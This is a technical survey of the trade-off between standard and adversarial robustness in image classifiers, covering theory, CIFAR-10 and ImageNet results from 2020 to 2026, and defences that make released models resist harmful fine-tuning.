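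A single example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For a robust error of at most 1%, the learner can average $n$ such examples. If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4 but not extremely small, the two rates are

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}\ \text{ (enough)}, \qquad n \le c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \text{ (too few)}$$

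where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With too few examples, every possible learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The rates differ only by the logarithm. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the data needed, and quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles it.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each centred at $+1$ or $-1$, with $\sigma = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The weights from a single example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the 10,000 products. The sum is about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one input in 10,000. An attacker can shift every feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by 0.25 times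 the total size of the weights. This total is about 40,700, so the attack subtracts about 10,200 and the classifier mislabels slightly more than half of the inputs. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from the weights and reduces their total size to about 15,100. The attack then subtracts only about 3,800, and almost every input keeps its correct label.

The lower bound holds for all algorithms because the attacker can use the best estimate of $\theta^\star$ that the $n$ training examples allow. If every entry of this estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker may subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. No algorithm trained only on those examples can then tell the two classes apart.

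This theorem is about low robust accuracy and does not show any loss of standard accuracy. With enough data, the standard and robust errors in the Gaussian model can both be at most 1%.

The data requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, and a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too, although linear classifiers without the rounding still need many. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

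Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network that fitted its training images even under attack had only 47% robust accuracy on new images.

### Distances between classes of images

More data can remove the loss only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues looked for one by measuring how far apart images with different labels are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure used to limit the attacker. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label.

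| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. The boxes of allowed changes around two images don't overlap when the images are more than 2ε apart, and all four datasets meet this condition.

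Yang and colleagues then proved that this separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier chooses the class containing the nearest possible input. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A change smaller than $r$ alters each distance by less than $r$, so the correct class is still the nearest and the classifier makes no mistakes, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem does not meet this condition, because its bell curves overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong.

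The proof assumes that every possible image of every class is available to build the classifier. A real classifier is trained on only a sample, and a new photograph of a frog may be closer to a training photograph of a deer than to any training photograph of a frog. Separation rules out one reason for a permanent loss, but does not show that training on 50,000 images could produce the ideal classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution, and that images of different classes might lie closer together in an unlimited sample.

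Classes can also be less well separated in the features a network computes than in the pixels themselves. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) found that, by its measures, the spread of these features within classes was larger than the separation between classes for every training method, dataset and architecture tested. This suggests that a trade-off can arise inside the network even when images of different classes are far apart.

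### Smoothness and generalization

If the ideal classifier exists, current training methods must be missing it. Yang and colleagues tested two possible reasons. A network might not be smooth enough, meaning that its output changes too much within the budget, or it might be smooth on the training images but generalize badly. They measured smoothness by the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, averaged over test images, so lower numbers mean a smoother network. The CIFAR-10 results include TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, at its strongest setting:

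| Training | Change in output per unit of input | Standard accuracy, training / test | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 100.0% / 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 26.2 | 99.8% / 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 13.1 | 98.9% / 84.5% | 48.6% |

The robust methods made the networks much smoother. But these networks' standard accuracy was 14 to 16 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 6 points lower for ordinary training. The gap in robust accuracy was larger, at 50 points for adversarial training.

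They then added *dropout*, an established method for improving generalization that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout adds little computation and improved both measures, so the original network was not on the trade-off frontier. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller. The most accurate robust network with dropout reached 86.4%, more than 7 points below the ordinary network.

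Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. Their experiments support their claim about poor generalization, but none of their methods closed the gap on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well, and stresses the amount of training data.

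### When correctly labelled data raises the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled training examples can harm generalization, even in linear regression without noise, where the true weights fit every example perfectly. Adversarial training adds only correctly labelled examples, because small changes to a photograph do not alter its label. The harm is still puzzling because one would expect more correct examples to help.

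In one example, three input features have true weights $(1, 0, t)$, so the correct output is the first feature plus $t$ times the third. The features are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The first has variance 1, the second has variance 7, and the third can have any variance. When several sets of weights fit the training data, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The standard error is the average squared error on new inputs. It equals the squared error in each weight times the variance of its feature, summed over the three features.

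The training set at first contains only the input $(0, 0, 1)$, whose correct output is $t$. This fixes the third weight at $t$ and leaves the others free, so the smallest-norm fit is $(0, 0, t)$. Only the first weight is wrong, and the standard error is

$$1\cdot(0-1)^2 + 7\cdot(0-0)^2 = 1$$

Now add the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest-norm way to achieve this is to make each of them 1/2. The fit becomes $(1/2, 1/2, t)$, with standard error

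$$1\cdot\left(\tfrac12-1\right)^2 + 7\cdot\left(\tfrac12-0\right)^2 = \tfrac14+\tfrac74 = 2$$

The new point has doubled the error, even though the true weights fit it exactly. It improved the first weight but worsened the second, which had happened to be correct, and the error grew because the second feature varies much more. The error would have stayed at 1 if the second feature had a variance of 3, and would have fallen to 1/2 if it had a variance of 1. Another correctly labeled point, such as $(0, 1, 0)$, would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero. The harm therefore requires both incomplete data and a learner whose bias toward small weights doesn't match how the inputs vary.

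Their staircase example is closer to adversarial training. The correct output is a staircase, but most inputs lie at the middle of a step, where a straight line fits them perfectly. Ordinary training finds this line from a few points, and it is accurate on almost all inputs. Robust training also requires the output to stay constant near each training point. With few points, this bends the fitted curve and causes large errors on steps without training points. With enough points to cover every step, the robust fit becomes more accurate than the ordinary one.

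### The gap on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether real images behave the same way. They trained ordinary and robust networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on random subsets as small as one fortieth of it. The robust networks had higher error on unperturbed images than the ordinary ones, but the gap shrank as the training set grew. They suggested that the gap would disappear with unlimited data, though they were extrapolating from at most 50,000 images.

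The experiments used a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues did, and it could fit the attacked images only at small perturbation budgets. On the full training set, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 94.6% to 94.2% at a budget of 1/255 and to 92.7% at 2/255. A trend at these budgets may not continue at 8/255, where the loss of accuracy is several times larger.

Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with the gap widening as they added images. The disagreement extends to MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2019 that robust networks had lower standard error than ordinary ones. They attributed the difference to their choice of starting weights, which improved training. If the starting weights can determine whether robust training helps or harms, a comparison across training-set sizes depends on the training method as well as the amount of data.

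### Robust self-training

If too little data causes the loss, extra images should reduce it, and they may not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed *robust self-training*, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets.

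Carmon and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. They found nearly the same on SVHN, where adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more. An ordinary classifier is not robust, but it can supply the missing labels because it only has to label unmodified images, which it does well.

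In the three-feature regression, robust self-training still requires the first two weights to add up to 1, but among the fits that meet this condition, it chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary fit, $(0, 0, t)$. Because the second feature varies more, this keeps the second weight small and gives $(7/8, 1/8, t)$. The standard error is 1/8, compared with 1 for the ordinary fit and 2 for the smallest-norm fit to both points. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary fit, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof requires that the allowed changes leave the correct output unchanged.

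For CIFAR-10, both groups used 500,000 unlabelled images from the collection of small web photographs that CIFAR-10 itself came from. With a budget of 8/255, they reported:

| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
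| TRADES | no | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies for both robust methods. Measured against the ordinary network in the first row, the loss from adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points. But the extra images also helped the ordinary classifier, so ordinary self-training is the fairer baseline. Against it, adversarial training still lost 4.6 points and TRADES 6.7, about three fifths and two thirds of their original losses.

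The loss in standard accuracy also depends on how the attacker can alter an image. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, robust training without extra images raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### A loss that remains with unlimited data

Linear regression can also have a permanent trade-off. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied outputs that are a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Their attacker may shift the input by a total distance of ε. For a model with weights $\theta$, the worst squared error on an example is

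$$\big(\,|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert\,\big)^2$$

Larger weights give the attacker more influence, so a defender can gain robustness by shrinking them. But shrinking them below their true values makes the predictions worse on unmodified inputs. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every best compromise multiplies all the true weights by the same factor. Their formulas give the following errors when the noise and the true weights both have a scaled size of 1 and ε is 0.5:

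| Weights, as a share of their true values | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

No amount of data or computing power improves on these pairs of standard and robust error. Reducing the weights to 80% gives about two thirds of the possible reduction in robust error and raises the standard error by only 4%, but the remaining third requires a much larger increase in standard error. Without the noise, the same formulas give no trade-off for ε below about 0.8, because the true weights then minimize both errors.

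Adversarial training reaches this frontier as the number of examples per weight grows, so more data does not always improve its results relative to ordinary training. With fewer examples than weights, moderate adversarial training lowered the standard error because it shrinks the weights, which also reduces overfitting. With ten examples per weight, ordinary training already estimated the weights well, and adversarial training began to raise the standard error at much smaller budgets. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their networks.

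Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more data can make a robust classifier worse. They used two bell-shaped classes and a linear classifier, and the result depended on how ε compared with $\mu$, the distance between a feature's centre and zero. Adversarial training keeps a feature only if its estimated centre is further than ε from zero. If $\mu$ is smaller than ε, training may keep the feature because a small sample overestimates $\mu$, but with a large sample the estimate is reliable and training drops the feature. The loss on unmodified inputs then rises with more data and never recovers. If ε is well below $\mu$, more data always helps. If ε is only slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again, and the rising stage can be arbitrarily long. A developer who saw the gap widen over a limited range of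 training-set sizes could not tell from that alone whether it was permanent.

### Which settings leave a permanent loss

*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) gives a general condition for a permanent loss. For squared-error regression and a common form of classification, the standard and robust errors of any predictor add up to at least one sixth of the average squared change that an attacker can cause in its output. If every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply within the budget, robustness must therefore reduce accuracy, even with unlimited data. The argument doesn't imply any loss if some nearly optimal predictor is smooth.

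| Setting | Loss with unlimited data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues | Yes | The most accurate classifier needs features that the attacker can reverse |
| Noisy linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues | Yes | Large weights are accurate but give the attacker more influence |
| Two bell-shaped classes with ε above $\mu$, Min and colleagues | Yes | Robust training drops useful features |
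| The same classes with ε below $\mu$ | No | Robust training eventually keeps every feature |
| Noiseless regression, Raghunathan and colleagues | No | The true weights are accurate, and allowed changes do not alter the output |
| Fully separated classes, Yang and colleagues | No | The nearest class stays the same under attack |

In the settings where the loss is permanent, the attacker can change the input enough to alter the best answer. In Javanmard and colleagues' regression, for example, the attacker's shift to the input changes the true output, but the robust error still uses the output for the original input.

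Raghunathan and colleagues argue that robustness need not permanently reduce accuracy on photographs, because the allowed perturbations are too small for people to notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. This shows that a robust classifier can match human accuracy, but not that it can reach the highest possible accuracy. An ordinary network may gain its last few points from patterns that people cannot see, like those in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. The loss that remained after 500,000 extra images fits either explanation, and from 2020 researchers tested both with much larger training sets, including millions of generated images.

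## 2020 to 2026: how far data, compute and scale have reduced the accuracy loss

Between 2020 and 2025, the standard accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers rose from 91.1% to 95.8%, and their robust accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.0%. Both improved because developers trained better networks for longer and on far more images. The most robust classifiers are still less accurate than the best ordinary ones, and the difference is larger on datasets with more classes.

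### Record results by year

Each network in this table set a record for robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results up to 2024 come from RobustBench. The last column compares each network's standard accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifier (99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, according to Bunzel).

| Date | Dataset and budget | Network | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary |
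|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 8.4 |
| March 2021 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 7.3 |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% | 6.2 |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 5.8 |
| 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | generated | 95.76% | 74.97% | 3.7 |
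| 2023 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | none | 78.9% | 59.6% | 12.1 |
| 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | over 1 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% | 7.1 |

The 2025 result is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Both ImageNet results are from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024). Robust ImageNet models improved a great deal before 2023. Bunzel puts the average standard accuracy of those from 2020 at only 60.3%.

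RobustBench lists neither the 2025 network nor the ViT-g/14. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. One 2024 entry adds an operation called MeanSparse, after training, to the network that holds the 73.71% record. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to this defence.

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the best ordinary classifiers have different architectures. The 2025 network is more accurate than the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench lists for comparison (94.78%), but this comparison understates the loss, because the 2025 network has a different architecture and was trained on many more images. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary network of the same architecture, trained on the same images.

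Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench were on average 21.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, compared with 5.9 points for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues later reached 82.45% standard and 44.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their standard accuracy was 7.2 points above the previous record holder's but 13.6 points below the best ordinary classifier's.

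### Images from diffusion models

Robust self-training had already shown that half a million extra photographs raise both accuracies. Developers then turned to *diffusion models*, which create new images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. RobustBench has four results for the WideResNet-70-16 that show the effect:

| Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
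|---|---|---|
| none (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Going from 1 million to 100 million images added only 0.2 points of standard accuracy and 1.9 points of robust accuracy. The better generator added about 4.5 points to each with half as many images, so image quality seems to have mattered more than the number of images. But the training recipes also differed, which may explain some of the improvement.

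Wu and colleagues varied only the share of generated images used to train a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. Such networks overfit easily when they have few examples. Trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone, the network reached 77.2% standard accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well. Most of the accuracy loss for this architecture therefore came from having too few images.

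The extra images also changed how the accuracies respond to the weighting parameter in TRADES. In the 2019 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, every increase in the weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who call this weight β, found a different pattern with 50 million generated images:

| β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
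| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Above β = 3, raising the weight further lowered both standard and robust accuracy, so those settings are not on the trade-off frontier. Raising β from 2 to 3 reduced standard accuracy by 0.9 points and increased robust accuracy by 0.1 points, a gain that may be only normal variation between training runs. The trade-off must reappear at some lower weight, since β = 0 is ordinary training.

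*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images as an extra training signal for the classifier. This raised both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when the training set already contained generated images.

### Larger networks and a billion photographs

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues increased the size of the network, the number of different images and the length of training. Adversarial training at this scale would normally take too much compute, so they did most of the training on shrunken images with an attack of only one or two steps, then trained briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Because web photographs rarely have class labels, the network learned to match each one to its caption.

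These are some of their results, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Network, from smaller to larger | Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | with ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
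| ViT-L | the same, trained for longer | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | the same, trained for longer | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | with 400 million from the web | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | with over 1 billion from the web | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy on the smallest dataset but 2.2 points on the dataset of 13 million images, so the larger network was of little use without more data. More varied images helped even when the total amount of training stayed the same, as the first ViT-L result with ImageNet-21K shows. None of these changes raised clean or robust accuracy at the expense of the other.

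The one-billion-parameter ViT-g/14 in the table of records used about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 250 times as much without their shortcuts. They saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

### A predicted limit near 90%

Whether more scale could solve the problem on CIFAR-10 was the subject of a study by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the dataset:

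$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The exponent $\beta$ is unrelated to the TRADES weight above. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but the loss $E'$ remains. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. $E'$ was 0.56 for one of Bartoldson and colleagues' best generators, and the formula gives 0.48 for a perfect generator, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formula also predicted the losses well for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

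The law showed that the 2023 networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network with 267 million weights. Their standard accuracies were nearly equal. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train the 2024 record holder in the table.

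Getting close to the limit would take far more computation. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, and the 2024 network needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. They conclude that progress depends on better algorithms and architectures.

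This estimate extrapolates from the largest training run by a factor of hundreds of millions, and it assumes one family of networks and one training method. The vision transformer of 2025 beat the 2024 record by 1.3 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of standard accuracy, so a different architecture can still help. Its robust accuracy is too far from 90% to test the limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* used a stricter measure, the share of images for which a proof shows that no attack can succeed, and found that each doubling of the training set improved this share by less than the one before.

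A limit on robust accuracy does not by itself imply a loss of standard accuracy, because a classifier could in principle label every unmodified image correctly and still fail on a tenth of the attacked ones.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images had changed so much that their original labels were no longer correct. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions.

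The raters were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, some because they showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

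The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit could be a coincidence. Three raters from the research team are a very small sample. The attack was also aimed at the network rather than the raters, and attacking a different network would have produced different images. The network had misclassified 632 of the test images before any attack, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognize from the start.

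Invalid images explain only part of the network's errors. Without them, its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, still about 17 points below the estimate for people, which rises to 96.46%.

The finding weakens two earlier arguments that robustness need not reduce accuracy on photographs. Yang and colleagues relied on the distances between images of different classes, but they could only measure images in the dataset. Attacks on a robust network find other images, within the perturbation budget, that people assign to a different class. Raghunathan and colleagues assumed that people cannot notice the allowed changes, but at 8/255 this is true of most images and apparently not all.

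### Comparisons with human perception since 2024

Later research suggests that networks have not come close to human perception, which weakens the case for blaming most of the remaining errors on the test. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network assigned the image to a chosen class, such as "cat", with that confidence. Many of the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

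They then estimated how many independent directions the images in the set vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class by the same measure. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly every image, which would explain why a small change is enough to make the network classify a dog as a cat.

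Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts. Even the most robust networks accepted far more varied images than the photographs would justify. But the photographs probably understate the variety that people accept, since people also recognize drawings and noisy pictures of cats. Salvatore and colleagues show a correlation, which does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines more than twenty robust ImageNet classifiers and likewise concludes that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories.

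### A general condition for a permanent loss

The experiments show that more data and larger networks reduce the accuracy loss, but they cannot show whether it would ever reach zero. Most proofs that the loss is permanent assume a particular artificial data distribution, though Bahmani's theorem does not.

Suppose a model predicts 2 for some input, and an attacker can change the prediction to 5. Robust error compares both predictions with the same correct value. If that value is 2, the attacked prediction is off by 3. If it is 3.5, both are off by 1.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the two losses add up to at least 2.25 whatever the correct value is, so they cannot both be small.

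Bahmani's general bound for a predictor $f$ is

$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\frac16\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\sup_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\rVert_1^2,\;\; \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert_1^2\Big\}$$

The left side is the sum of the standard error $R(f)$ and the robust error $R_\varepsilon(f)$. The first term in the braces is the average squared change an attacker can cause in the output. The second term measures how random the correct outputs are, using two of them, $Y$ and $Y'$, drawn independently for the same input. For the example above, the bound gives 9/6 = 1.5, which is weaker than the exact value of 2.25.

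The main assumption is that if two predictions are far apart and share a correct answer, at least one of them must have a large loss. This holds for squared error and for the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimize. It also holds for a count of mistakes, where the standard and robust error rates must add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of a decision boundary, because the model either already misclassifies each such input or can be made to do so by an attack.

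The bound applies to each predictor separately, so it proves a trade-off only when every nearly optimal predictor's output changes sharply within the perturbation budget. Even the best predictor makes the errors in the randomness term when there is no attacker, so they are not part of the accuracy lost to robustness.

Linear regression shows when the condition holds. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true weights have length $\lVert\theta_\star\rVert$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker can move the input by a total distance of ε. Unless the noise already obscures most of the signal, robustness requires a substantial loss of accuracy once ε is much larger than $\sigma/\lVert\theta_\star\rVert$, because the attacker can then shift the prediction by much more than the noise does. If the attacker can instead shift every feature by ε, the threshold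 is divided by the square root of the number of features. With 10,000 features and the same ratio of signal to noise, it is 100 times lower than with one.

Bahmani's theorem compares predictors on the full data distribution and leaves out finite training sets, so it does not address the accuracy losses that generated images have removed. It also does not establish whether a smooth and nearly optimal classifier exists for photographs. The invalid CIFAR-10 images suggest that no classifier can both agree with people and keep the original label under every allowed change. A classifier that changed its answer only where people do would lose robust accuracy on those images, but its standard accuracy could still be as high as people's.

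### Robust networks as a starting point for new tasks

Standard accuracy measures only how useful a classifier is on its original task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) retrained adversarially trained and ordinary ImageNet classifiers for other image classification tasks. The adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new tasks.

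## 2023 to 2024: adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning, and the capability it costs

Learning new tasks well is an advantage in an image classifier, but a developer who releases a model's weights wants fine-tuning to fail when the new task is harmful. The defence therefore has to train the model against fine-tuning. The early methods all repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task and adjust the original so that the copy learns badly. This did little damage to ordinary performance in small models, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points in a language model with eight billion parameters.

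### Blocking one task in a small language model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, presented at a conference in August 2023, wanted to remove an attacker's reason for using a released model at all. Fine-tuning it on the harmful task should work no better than training a network that starts from random weights. They measured the attacker's advantage as

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta)=\max_{f}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

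Here, $\mathcal{M}$ is performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, and $\theta^{r}$ are random weights. The attacker may choose the best fine-tuning procedure $f$ for each starting point, within a fixed search budget. An advantage of zero or less means the released weights do not help the attacker. No defence can do much better than this, since an attacker can always discard the released weights and train from random ones.

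Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for $K$ steps. The outer loop then updates the original:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^{d}-\frac1K\sum_{k}\ell^{h}_{k}\Big)$$

The loss $\ell^{h}_{k}$ measures how badly the copy does the harmful task after $k$ steps, and the minus sign makes training raise it. The loss $\ell^{d}$ is for a task the defender wants the model to remain able to do, and has the same purpose as TAR's retain loss.

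Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognize each person's profession but not to learn to recognize their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network learned to recognize gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 outer steps of training, attackers who tried 50 fine-tuning configurations did about as well as they would have from random weights. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. A version with no simulated steps, which only tried to erase gender from the model's activations, had no effect on the attackers' results.

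On a question with two possible answers, a model that is always wrong has a very high loss, but an attacker can make every answer right by reversing it. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the harmful loss, which improved the protection slightly.

The protected model did not get worse at recognising professions. It learned the task from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but it had practised it throughout its 50,000 training steps. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their method, and they left to future work whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks. The experiment shows that a defender can block one task and keep another, but not that a large model would keep its general abilities.

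### Image models that resist retraining

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the same idea to image models. Their main classifier recognized ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and they tried to stop it from learning CIFAR-10. Each round simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning, with learning rates and batch sizes drawn at random, and then trained the model on its original task. After 800 rounds, they fine-tuned the classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes over the data:

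| Starting point | Accuracy on original task | CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | not applicable | 62.7% |
| Unprotected classifier | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Protected classifier | 96.2% | 15.2% |

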